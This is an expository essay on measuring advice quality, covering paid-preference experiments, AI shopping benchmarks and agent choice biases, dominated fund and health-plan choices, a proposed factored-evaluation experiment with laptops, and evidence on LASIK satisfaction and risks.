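The same reasoning applies to laptops. One participant buys for the student, who gives speed a weight of 0.2, and another buys for the video editor, who gives it 0.8. Each participant receives $20 times the value of the laptop they choose.

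| Laptop chosen | Pay when buying for the student | Pay when buying for the editor |
|---|---|---|
| A | $16.00 | $10.00 |
| B | $9.40 | $16.60 |
| C | $7.60 | $15.40 |

Both participants only need to prefer more money to less, whether or not they want a laptop. In a later chapter, Smith compared a participant who cannot redeem their purchases with an investor who buys Chrysler shares but has no claim on the company's earnings or assets, since neither has much reason to buy.

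The method works only if participants always prefer a larger payment and understand how it depends on their choices, so a flat fee for turning up would not work. The payment must also be large enough to outweigh the effort and boredom of the task. Participants should know only their own payments, so that envy or generosity doesn't affect their choices.

Smith recognised that these conditions can fail when people find a decision tiresome, enjoy winning for its own sake, or care what others earn. In the laptop example, someone buying for the editor loses only $1.20 by taking C instead of B. They might reasonably decide that avoiding that loss isn't worth ten more minutes of reading, and the experimenter would then record a sensible use of time as a mistake.

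### Shopping tasks with a computed answer

AI agents don't need cash, so AI benchmarks replace the payment with an instruction and a score. An early example is *WebShop* (2022), by Yao, Chen, Yang and colleagues, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. They showed crowd workers a product and had them write a request that it would satisfy. An agent received only the request, then had to search the shop and buy something. Its score was

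t × (a + o + c) ÷ (A + O + 1)

where A is the number of attributes in the request and O the number of options, such as a colour or size. The purchase matches a of the attributes and o of the options, and c is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if not. The factor t lowers the score for the wrong type of product.

For example, a request for a light, waterproof, blue backpack under $60 has two attributes (light and waterproof), one option (blue) and a price limit. A $70 backpack that meets the other three requirements scores 0.75, which is high for something the asker can't buy if they have only $60. The best model in 2022 earned a perfect score on 29% of tasks, compared with 59% for human experts.

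Each request began with a product, so at least one right answer always existed. But real shoppers sometimes want a laptop that nobody makes, and a good adviser would tell them so.

*GroundCocoa* (2025), by Kohli, Kumar and Sun, uses flights instead of products and logical conditions instead of a list of features. The model has to pick from several flights the one that satisfies a traveller's conditions. A simple condition might be: "If I leave before 9 a.m., the flight must be direct. If I leave later, it must cost less than $400."

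| Flight | Departure | Stops | Price | Satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 a.m. | 1 | $350 | No |
| 2 | 11 a.m. | 1 | $380 | Yes |
| 3 | 11 a.m. | 0 | $450 | No |

This resembles the case of the writer who valued battery life only in a laptop light enough to carry. No fixed weights can express the rule, because stops matter only before 9 a.m. and the $400 limit applies only afterwards. A question tree that gave prices to one worker and stops to another would therefore need someone to combine their answers correctly. The best model in the study, GPT-4 Turbo, was right at most 67% of the time. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

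Shopping benchmarks from 2026 set longer tasks. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) asks agents to fill a basket within a budget using coupons. Its designers wrote each task around a valid basket they had already assembled, so every task can be done, and they kept that basket hidden. The best of 22 configurations of 11 agents succeeded on 61.2% of the 291 tasks. AI models did part of the marking and agreed with expert-reviewed human judgments about 97% of the time.

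Coupons can make a naive decomposition fail. Suppose one shop sells a backpack for $60 and headphones for $45, with $20 off orders over $100. Another sells them for $55 and $42 with no discount. If two workers each look for the lowest price on one item, both will choose the second shop and the total will be $97, although buying both items from the first shop would cost $85.

The hidden basket proves only that an acceptable answer exists, so other baskets can also pass. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can satisfy a set of constraints, but does not measure which valid basket a particular shopper would like best.

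*MMShopBench* (2026) uses logs of real shopping conversations, including images, to recreate the task in a test shop with 100,000 products. Agents sometimes overlooked valid products when choosing, and a method that rechecked the evidence recovered some of them. *EComAgentBench* (2026) is closer to the student's problem with the Windows program because it spreads the shopper's hidden intent across a long task, which makes the need itself harder to find.

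In all these tests, as in the one by Ta and colleagues with simulated users, the need exists before the conversation begins and does not change during it, although the agent may have to discover it.

### Counting dominated purchases

When one option is dominated, as C is by B, researchers can count every purchase of C as a mistake without assigning a profile.

Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, applied this idea to two shopping aids in a simulated online shop. Shoppers often screen many products first and then compare a few closely. To help with screening, a recommendation agent let participants enter how much they cared about each attribute and what minimum they would accept, then listed the products that fitted best. To help with the later comparison, a comparison matrix showed selected products side by side.

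Only 7% of participants who used the recommendation agent chose a dominated product, compared with 35% of those without help. The recommendation agent and the comparison matrix both led people to consider fewer but better products. The matrix, however, improved only some measures of decision quality.

The recommendation agent's result follows partly from how it ranks products. A tool that ranks by a weighted sum will place B above C with any positive weights, even random ones unrelated to the participant's answers. The fall from 35% to 7% is good evidence that people followed the list, but it doesn't show that the list matched what each of them wanted.

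Häubl and Trifts therefore also let participants switch to another product after their purchase. A student who bought B instead of A has not bought a dominated laptop, but may switch when shown A again. Participants who had used the recommendation agent switched less often, which suggests that the agent also helped people choose among products that were not dominated.

Switching depends on what the participant wants, so unlike counting dominated products, it covers ordinary trade-offs. But the experimenter can't be sure that participants who keep a product chose well, because they may keep it out of trust in the tool that recommended it. Participants also had not used the product, so the measure is closer to a second considered preference than to the later exchange offer described in the discussion of satisfaction.

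### Four funds with the same shares

Experimenters can use financial products to offer options that are nearly identical except for price. *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010) had people read the prospectuses of four funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and then divide $10,000 among them. The funds invest in the same shares, so their returns before fees should be almost the same, and the best choice is to put all the money in the cheapest one. A fund that charges half a percentage point more costs an investor with $10,000 about $50 a year.

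The researchers paid randomly selected participants according to how their portfolios later performed. This design combines a dominated option with an assigned preference, because the payment gave people a reason to minimise fees.

Most participants did not minimise fees. When the researchers presented the fees clearly, portfolios moved towards cheaper funds, but more than 80% of participants still did not put all their money in the cheapest fund. Many relied on each fund's average annual return since its launch. That number is nearly useless for comparing funds that hold the same shares, because a fund launched just before a boom will have a better record than one launched just after it.

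Outside a laboratory, a more expensive fund is not necessarily dominated, because its customers might be paying for financial advice or a helpful telephone line. Choi and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their experiment, because participants could not use any such services and still chose expensive funds.

The 80% figure is also strict, because it makes no distinction between someone who put $9,900 in the cheapest fund and someone who put nothing in it. To compare advisers, an experimenter would do better to calculate how much each portfolio cost in unnecessary fees.

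People with more financial knowledge paid lower fees, and those who chose expensive funds were much less confident in their choices. This difference in confidence is a reason for experiments on factored evaluation to record each judge's confidence as well as their verdict. If judges who choose dominated options also tend to be unsure, the experimenter could send the unsure judges' questions to more judges.

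### Health plans that cost more in every case

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor found dominated choices with much higher stakes in *Choose to Lose* (2017), a study of the health plans chosen by 23,894 employees of an American company. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split medical costs between patient and insurer. Most employees chose a plan that was financially dominated by another, and their unnecessary spending came to 24% of the premiums for their chosen plans.

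One health insurance plan can be worse than another however healthy or ill the buyer is. A deductible is the amount patients pay towards their own treatment before the insurance starts to pay. Suppose one plan has a $500 deductible and another has a $1,000 deductible, and both pay for everything above it. The plan with the lower deductible costs $700 more in premiums but saves the patient at most $500 on treatment.

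| Medical bills in the year | Cost with $500 deductible | Cost with $1,000 deductible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $700 | $0 | $700 |
| $500 | $1,200 | $500 | $700 |
| $800 | $1,200 | $800 | $400 |
| $1,000 or more | $1,200 | $1,000 | $200 |

A person who hates risk should still prefer the $1,000 deductible, because it is cheaper even in the worst year.

But small details can mean that the supposedly dominated plan isn't always worse. American employees often pay premiums from untaxed income. At a tax rate of 30%, the extra $700 in premiums costs the employee $490. Someone with high medical bills would then spend $990 on the extra premium and deductible under the plan with the $500 deductible, $10 less than the $1,000 deductible under the other plan. An employee with no savings might also have good reason to pay more in small monthly amounts to avoid a $1,000 bill in January.

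Bhargava and colleagues used hypothetical choices to test some other explanations. They concluded that employees chose dominated plans mainly because they understood insurance poorly, rather than because of the size of the menu or an informed wish to avoid high deductibles. Low-income employees were more likely to choose dominated plans, which fits that conclusion but would also be expected if some employees worried about finding the cash to pay a high deductible.

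Most employees could have switched to a better plan the following year but did not. Häubl and Trifts treated switching as a sign that the first choice had been poor, but these employees kept their poor choices. A low rate of switching is therefore weak evidence of good advice unless someone has first shown people the alternative clearly.

Dominated health plans are common. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor used an American survey of employers to examine firms that offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan. At 65% of these firms, the high-deductible plan had the lower maximum cost for the year. They estimated that it dominated the other plan financially at roughly half of the firms. This share is smaller because a plan that is cheaper in the worst year may still cost more in a year with moderate bills.

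A financially dominated plan can still be a reasonable choice. At another firm, two plans might give access to different doctors, and an employee could reasonably pay more to keep seeing the same one. The plans in *Choose to Lose* did not differ in this way, which makes its menu better for testing advice. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) extends this research by combining a survey of employees at a large public university with their benefits records from 2014 to 2017. It examines whether people who choose dominated health plans also tend to miss out on their employer's retirement contributions.

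### AI agents and the order of the options

Researchers have also run dominance tests on AI shopping agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), agents chose from a mock shopping page on which the researchers could change one detail at a time. When one product had a clearly higher rating, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time. Newer agents do better on such simple tasks, according to the study.

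Most of the experiment had no single right answer. The researchers instead randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to see what changed the agents' choices. They used a choice model in which a change with coefficient β moves a product's chance of selection from P to

P·e^β ÷ (1 − P + P·e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for an "Overall Pick" label was 1.06. The label would therefore raise a product's 10% chance of selection to 24.3%. The table shows how other changes would affect the same product's chance.

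| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Position also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which also appeared when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

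Sellers could exploit the agents' habits by rewording product descriptions. The researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, then repeated 200 trials with the same shuffled positions. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of cases, but one mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

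According to the study, "shopping has no single 'right' product". But if one product is best, changing the order of the products can reveal mistakes without an answer key. Suppose an agent buys laptop A in 70% of trials when A is listed first and 40% when it is listed last, with equal numbers of each. The agent is wrong 45% of the time if A is the right answer and at least 55% of the time if it isn't, so its error rate is at least 45% either way. This calculation doesn't apply if the two laptops suit the asker equally well or are on a par, because position is then a harmless way to break the tie.

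Labels and ratings are harder to interpret. In a real shop, an "Overall Pick" label may contain useful information about a product, so an agent that takes it into account is not necessarily making a mistake. The experiment assigned the labels at random, but the agents could not have known this.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents for customers search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The customers and businesses are artificial, so the researchers can calculate how much each customer gains from a purchase and compare it with the best available result. All the models showed a strong bias towards the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer.

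Later evidence suggests that the problem depends on how an agent is set up. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions run with five language models against data on human shoppers. The models searched more extensively than people and were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mainly at lower levels of reasoning effort. An experiment that uses AI judges should therefore report their reasoning effort as well as randomising the order of the options.

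### A factored-evaluation experiment with laptops

These methods could be combined into a test of factored evaluation. The experimenter writes pages for laptops A, B and C with invented brand names, so that neither people nor AI models can rely on what they already know. Each page has about 5,000 characters of specifications and reviews. A judge may read only 650 characters in total, about 4% of the text. Ought used the same 650-character limit for album reviews.

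The judge receives an assigned profile with three parts:

- strict requirements, such as a budget or a program the laptop must run
- a weight for each attribute
- a scale that converts facts into scores, for example from hours of battery life to a number between 0 and 1

The experimenter removes any laptop that breaks a requirement and computes the weighted sum for the rest. The best laptop should lead by at least 0.1, so that a small disagreement about one score can't reverse the answer.

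Two experts read everything. The honest one recommends the best laptop, and the misleading one recommends another and earns a bonus if the judge chooses it. As in Ought's experiments, the experts may lie about anything except quotations. The judge earns a fixed bonus for choosing the best laptop. This is simpler than paying in proportion to the chosen laptop's value, because with a fixed bonus, even a cautious judge should choose the laptop they think is most likely to be the best.

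Suppose the profile is the student's, and the misleading expert recommends B and quotes a review from A's page in which the battery "was flat by lunchtime". The judge asks what the reviewer had been doing, and this question goes to a new judge with two new answers. The honest expert quotes the next sentence, in which the reviewer explains that they had played a game all morning at full brightness. The new judge can settle this without knowing anything about the student. Other subquestions, such as whether A's battery is good enough, would go to judges who can see the relevant part of the profile.

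The same pages should also appear with the video editor's profile, for which B is the right answer. A judge who always prefers the more impressive laptop will be right for one profile and wrong for the other. Counting a pair as correct only when both verdicts are right would expose this preference, and random guessing would succeed on only 25% of pairs. Different people should judge the two profiles, because someone who had already read about the laptops would have an advantage.

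Some trials should offer B and C instead, so that the right answer doesn't depend on the weights. If judges do well on these trials but badly on those with A and B, they can probably establish the facts but have trouble applying the profile. It is better not to offer all three laptops at once, because B is better than C on every attribute but A is not, and Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding this kind of decoy can draw people towards the option that dominates it.

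The experiment needs several conditions to show where any benefit comes from.

| Condition | What the judge can use |
|---|---|
| Excerpts | 650 characters chosen at random |
| Experts | The two recommendations and their quotations |
| Question tree | The same, plus up to six subquestions for other judges |
| Full pages | All the text and plenty of time |

If people with the full pages often choose wrongly, the profile is probably too confusing and the other results mean little. The most important comparison is between experts alone and the question tree. To distinguish 60% correct from 70% with the usual standards, the experimenter would need about

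(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 350

verdicts in each condition. If every verdict in the question-tree condition used six subquestions and no further ones, that condition would require 2,450 separate judgments. Human judges would make this expensive, but AI judges could do much of the work once a smaller trial had checked that people gave similar verdicts.

### What the assigned profile removes

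A good result would show that judges can find the best laptop for a known set of needs when one expert is trying to mislead them. It would not show that judges can help someone who is unsure of their needs. The profile already includes the statistics program and a numerical weight on speed, so nobody has to discover that the student uses the program or decide how much a faster machine is worth.

This takes away one of the misleading expert's best tactics. The story about carrying B through airports could sway an undecided asker, but a judge who understands the payment rule should ignore it, because it can't change the rule. Success would therefore be weak evidence that factored evaluation can resist marketing.

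The experimenter could restore some of the difficulty by keeping the payment rule secret. Participants would first try several laptops, receive a small payment for each and learn which features raised the payment. They would then have to describe their needs from experience, and some would probably get them wrong, as real askers do. The experimenter could still compute the right answer from the rule.

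Participants still could not revise those needs. If an adviser convinced a participant that portability mattered more than they had thought, the experimenter could check the claim against the secret rule and mark it right or wrong. The same argument may make a real student care more about portability, but the experimenter would have no rule for judging whether they should.

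## The laser eye surgery question judged by each standard

Assigning the patient a set of preferences would turn Stuhlmüller's question about laser eye surgery into a calculation. Real patients have to weigh the choice for themselves, and decades of medical evidence show how their decisions would fare when measured against later satisfaction, considered preference and expert judgement.

LASIK is the most popular form of the surgery. A surgeon cuts a flap in the cornea (the clear front of the eye), reshapes the tissue underneath with a laser and puts the flap back. Two invented askers are both 30 years old and short-sighted, and both wear glasses. One drives a delivery lorry at night, and the other teaches swimming and cannot tolerate contact lenses.

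### What patients report afterwards

Most patients are satisfied. *LASIK world literature review* (Solomon and colleagues, 2009) pooled 19 studies of operations between 1995 and 2003 and found that 2,097 of 2,198 patients (95.4%) were satisfied, with rates in individual studies ranging from 87.2% to 100%. A follow-up review covered research published between January 2008 and August 2015, according to OphthalmologyWeb's *New Study Confirms LASIK Safety, Efficacy and Patient Satisfaction*. The American Refractive Surgery Council, an industry body, gives a rate of "up to 98 percent" in *New LASIK Research*, which is a maximum, not an average.

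The rate also depends on how researchers classify indifferent patients. *Reversal of Myopic Correction for Patients Intolerant to LASIK* cites a study in which 84% were pleased and the other 16% were "indifferent or dissatisfied". An indifferent patient lowers the satisfaction rate without raising the dissatisfaction rate.

Two American studies known as PROWL (Patient-Reported Outcomes With LASIK) also asked about symptoms. They enrolled 262 Navy personnel and 312 civilians, who filled in an online questionnaire before surgery and again after one and three months (Eydelman, Hilmantel, Tarver and colleagues, 2017, *Symptoms and Satisfaction of Patients*). Only the Navy group answered again at six months, and surgeons could not see the answers (Wilkinson, *Introduction to the LASIK Quality of Life Collaboration Project*). This privacy probably helped, because patients reported symptoms more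 readily on the questionnaire than to their doctors (Seminara, *Postoperative Symptoms and Satisfaction With LASIK Surgery*).

| Result | Navy | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| New visual symptoms at three months | 43% | 46% |
| Normal dry-eye score before surgery | 55% | 44% |
| Normal dry-eye score at three months | 66% | 65% |

"Visual symptoms" here means double images, glare, halos or starbursts (rays around lights). The first row covers only people whose eyes were healthy before surgery, as The New York Times' *Blurred Vision, Burning Eyes* (2018) makes clear. The confidence intervals run from about 31% to 58%, which implies that each study had only about 60 such people. About 28% of those with normal dry-eye scores before surgery had dry-eye symptoms three months later.

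Yet only 1% to 4% of participants were dissatisfied with their vision after surgery, and 1% to 2% were dissatisfied with the surgery itself. Healio's *LASIK patients report high satisfaction rate in FDA outcomes study* (2015) reports that before surgery, 14.2% of one group and 8.2% of the other were "completely dissatisfied" with their vision.

Symptoms became less common overall even though many people developed new ones. Results for one laser in *Comparison of Zeiss MEL90 and Alcon WaveLight EX500 Excimer Lasers* (2025) show how this is possible. The table gives the number of short-sighted patients with each symptom six months after surgery.

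| Before surgery | Glare at six months | Halos at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Had the symptom | 17 of 66 (26%) | 19 of 71 (27%) |
| Did not have it | 7 of 108 (6%) | 14 of 103 (14%) |

The number of people with halos fell from 71 to 33, but 14 of those 33 had not had them before. A lorry driver who already sees halos around headlights has a good chance of losing them, but one who sees none could develop them.

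### People missing from the satisfaction figures

PROWL enrolled 574 people, of whom 534 had surgery. ESCRS's *LASIK studies and visual symptoms* reports that 16 of 496 patients, or 3%, were not satisfied at three or six months. The other 38 people who had surgery are missing from that count. If all of them were dissatisfied, the rate would be 54 out of 534, or 10%. The true rate is probably much closer to 3%, but people with bad results may have had more or less reason than others to stop answering.

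The Navy participants also differed from many people who ask about laser eye surgery. Their average age was 29, and Ophthalmology Times' *PROWL-1 provides new insights* reports that 79% were men and about half mainly wore contact lenses. Neither PROWL study followed people who had considered surgery and kept their glasses.

This last group matters most for scoring advice. By Solomon and colleagues' figures, an adviser who tells everybody to have surgery would be right about 95% of the time, while advice to keep wearing glasses would get no score. Even among people who have surgery, dissatisfaction is too rare to distinguish advisers easily. If 4% of one adviser's patients were dissatisfied and 2% of another's, an experimenter would need about 1,140 patients per adviser to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

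The closest comparison group comes from CRSToday's *Three-Year Longitudinal Survey Comparing Visual Satisfaction With LASIK and Contact Lenses*. People who had LASIK reported much higher satisfaction, easier night driving and fewer visual disturbances than people who kept wearing contact lenses. But participants chose for themselves whether to have LASIK, so the groups may have differed from the start. It is also the wrong comparison for both askers, who wear glasses. Dry eye was already common among the contact-lens wearers and was no more common one to three years after LASIK. For glasses wearers, the survey's findings suggested a need for closer treatment of dry eye before and after surgery.

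Being satisfied with the operation is also different from being happier. Negishi, Toda and colleagues (2020) found in *Subjective Happiness and Satisfaction in Postoperative Anisometropic Patients after Refractive Surgery* that the average happiness of 472 LASIK patients rose in the first month but was close to its original level by six months. An experimenter who used happiness as the answer key would therefore get a different result at one month than at six.

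Many people with new symptoms may have been satisfied because their symptoms were mild, or worth tolerating to get rid of glasses. Patients had also chosen the surgery and could not undo it, and experiments by Brehm and by Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people grow fonder of such choices. The satisfaction rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### What an informed asker would choose

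A researcher collecting considered preferences about LASIK would have to include people who declined it. PROWL did not do this. It enrolled 40 people who did not have surgery, but some of them may have been medically unsuitable. In the contact-lens survey, people who wore lenses for another three years had not necessarily considered surgery and rejected it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a decision checklist that could help researchers collect such choices. Its draft guidance, *Laser-Assisted In Situ Keratomileusis (LASIK) Lasers* (2022), recommends that manufacturers supply the checklist, which would cover alternatives, reasons not to have surgery and common risks. Patients would initial each part, and both patient and surgeon would sign it. A signature would show that the patient had accepted the information, but not that surgery suits them better than glasses.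 A researcher could give the same checklist to people before they book an operation, record everyone's choice after a week, and ask both those who chose surgery and those who declined it about regret a year later.

Contact lenses can give some patients part of the experience of life after surgery in advance. The driver could wear them for a month to find out how much it is worth to be free of glasses, but the swimming teacher cannot. Monovision, in which the surgeon corrects one eye for distance and the other for close work, is also hard to judge without experiencing it. FDA's *What are the risks and how can I find the right doctor* tells patients considering it to try it with contact lenses first, because many people cannot get used to it.

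Nobody can try out permanent halos in this way. The draft guidance recommends pictures of them, with a warning that the pictures may not match what a patient would see. A patient can have one eye treated first and see how it responds, which the FDA considers safer than treating both on the same day, but the surgery on that eye can't be undone.

### What the experts advise

For some people the FDA's advice is clear. The draft lists severe dry eye, a cornea that is too thin and an active eye infection among the contraindications, which are reasons not to have LASIK at all. Mild or moderate dry eye is a warning, so patient and doctor should weigh it carefully. Driving at night is a precaution, the lowest of the three categories.

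For everybody else, the agency leaves the decision to the asker. Its advice page tells patients to weigh risks and benefits by their "own personal value system" and to avoid being influenced by friends who have had the surgery or doctors who encourage it. An older FDA page, *When is LASIK not for me?*, archived in 2008, came closer to giving an answer. It said that people were probably not good candidates if they were not risk takers, if surgery would jeopardise their career or if cost was an issue. The first and third conditions depend on the person's attitudes and finances, not their eyes.

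Surgeons and manufacturers objected strongly to the 2022 draft. The American Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgery considered it "highly biased and misleading to potential patients" (Hillman, 2022) and asked the FDA to withdraw it. The society's complaints in Insight's *Opposition to proposed FDA guidance on LASIK surgery* include a lack of balance, missing references to research and interference between doctor and patient. Device makers argued that a surgeon who knows the patient's eyes should explain the alternatives, according to Al-Faruque's *Industry groups challenge FDA's LASIK guidance, call for withdrawal* (2022). *FDA's Draft Guidance for Laser-Assisted In Situ Keratomileusis (LASIK) Lasers* (2022), a summary of more than 650 comments by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes a wider range of views, from "timely and beneficial" to calls for withdrawal.

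The comment period closed in November 2022, when the FDA told Good Morning America that it could not give a firm timeline for a final version. The FDA does not appear to have issued the final version by late 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists four final guidances as priorities, none of them on LASIK.

An experimenter who wanted an expert answer key would therefore have to choose between experts, even on questions of fact. A brochure for pilots from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, puts the risk of night glare, including halos and starbursts, at 1 in 50. The FDA draft estimates that about 41% of patients may have visual symptoms six months after surgery. Much of the difference probably comes from how each document defines the problem, because the draft also says that only around 4% find their symptoms very or extremely bothersome, and that, without glasses or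 contact lenses, around 2% have a lot of difficulty with usual activities or have to give some up.

The draft's long-term figures are hard to reconcile. According to the draft, five years after surgery fewer than 2% of patients notice disturbances such as glare and halos, but around 8% may have moderate or a lot of difficulty driving at night. In a factored-evaluation experiment, one expert could quote the first figure to reassure the driver and the other the second to discourage the driver. A judge could confirm that both quotations were accurate and still not know which to rely on.

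The draft's checklist also leaves out how many people had these problems before surgery. In PROWL's Navy group, 29% to 49% of patients already had visual symptoms, depending on the symptom, according to Ophthalmology Times. The driver needs to know how much surgery would change the risk, which requires comparing rates before and after it.

### The lorry driver and the swimming teacher

The table divides the surgery question into subquestions for the two askers.

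| Subquestion | Lorry driver | Swimming teacher |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients have dry-eye symptoms at six months? | Up to 27% | Up to 27% |
| How long must patients stay out of swimming pools? | At least a week | At least a week |
| How much would that week cost? | Nothing | A week's teaching |
| Are the corneas thick enough? | Depends on an examination | Depends on an examination |
| Is there a sign of dry eye? | None known | Yes, lens intolerance |
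| How bad would it be to see poorly at night? | It could end a career | It would be a nuisance |
| How much is life without glasses worth? | Only the driver can say | Only the teacher can say |

An examination can determine the thickness of the corneas and the cause of the lens intolerance. These two answers may differ between patients, but they don't depend on a patient's preferences. The costs and benefits also depend on the asker's life.

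The teacher seems to have more to gain, since glasses are awkward in a pool and contact lenses are not an option. But according to the draft, being unable to tolerate lenses may be a sign of dry eye, and severe dry eye rules out LASIK even if treatment has brought it under control. A question tree that recorded "cannot wear lenses" only as a reason for surgery could lead to a recommendation of surgery for someone who should not have it. As with the student's Windows program, a worker has to ask about the reason for the stated need.

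For the driver, the answer may depend on the disputed risk. Let b be the value of living without glasses, L the cost of serious trouble driving at night and p the extra chance of that trouble because of surgery. If nothing else matters, surgery is worthwhile when

b > pL

Suppose L is 20b for the driver and 2b for the teacher. If p is 8%, the expected loss is 1.6b for the driver, who should keep the glasses, and 0.16b for the teacher, who should have surgery if the examination finds no problem. If p is 2%, the driver's expected loss falls to 0.4b and surgery is worthwhile for both. Neither 8% nor 2% is an established estimate of the extra risk, but if experts disagreed about which was correct, their disagreement would affect the driver's answer and not the teacher's.

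The three standards would mark a recommendation to have surgery as follows.

| Standard | Driver | Teacher without dry eye | Teacher with severe dry eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later satisfaction | Right, judging by the average patient | Right, judging by the average patient | No suitable figure |
| Considered preference | Depends on the risk and the driver's view of it | Probably right | Probably wrong |
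| Expert judgement | No verdict, but a precaution | No verdict | Wrong |

The considered preferences in the table are guesses based on the assumed costs, and a real teacher without dry eye might still refuse because they can't bear the thought of eye surgery. Satisfaction rates average over patients with very different jobs, so they don't distinguish the driver from the teacher without dry eye. They are also of little use for a teacher with severe dry eye, because a careful surgeon would turn away such a patient before any follow-up survey.

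### Which answers an experiment could score

Questions about documents are the easiest to score. An experimenter could ask how many patients in PROWL were dissatisfied, or whether the FDA draft treats night driving as a contraindication, and find the answer in the text. These questions would test reading comprehension, as Ought's experiments with reviews did, but with more opportunities for misleading quotations.

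The experimenter could also score whether an adviser recognises people who should not have surgery, however much they dislike glasses. Several surgeons would examine the same patients independently, and the answer key would include only the cases they agreed on. Pairs of patients who differ only in whether they have severe dry eye would show whether the adviser had found the decisive fact or simply said no to anyone who mentioned discomfort.

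Another option is to score predictions about symptoms. The National Eye Institute's *Patient-Reported Outcomes with LASIK* offers clinical and survey data on more than 500 PROWL patients to researchers who sign a user agreement. An adviser could see each patient's records from before surgery and give a probability of glare afterwards. The experimenter could score these probabilities by average squared error, as Evans and colleagues did. In the MEL90 results above, predicting the overall rate of 14% for everyone would give an error of 0.119. Predicting 26% for patients who already had glare and 6% for the rest would give 0.110. Asking whether a patient already has glare therefore reduces the error a little.

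None of this establishes a correct answer to whether the driver should have surgery. A grader could credit the adviser for finding the night-driving precaution, asking whether the driver already sees halos, and explaining that the answer depends on how much poor night vision would matter to the driver. But to mark "yes" or "no" as correct, the grader would need the driver's own considered choice, recorded before the adviser could influence it.

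A randomised experiment could at least compare advisers. The FDA has qualified a short questionnaire based on PROWL for use in developing medical devices. According to the FDA, it includes a question about satisfaction with current vision, which someone who kept their glasses can answer as easily as someone who had LASIK. An experimenter could randomly assign askers to one of two advisers, let them decide, and ask everyone that question a year later. The question would still not capture everything that matters to the two askers. A swimming teacher could be satisfied with how well their glasses work on land and still wish every day for surgery. A lorry driver could be delighted with their daytime vision after surgery but have had to give up the night shift.
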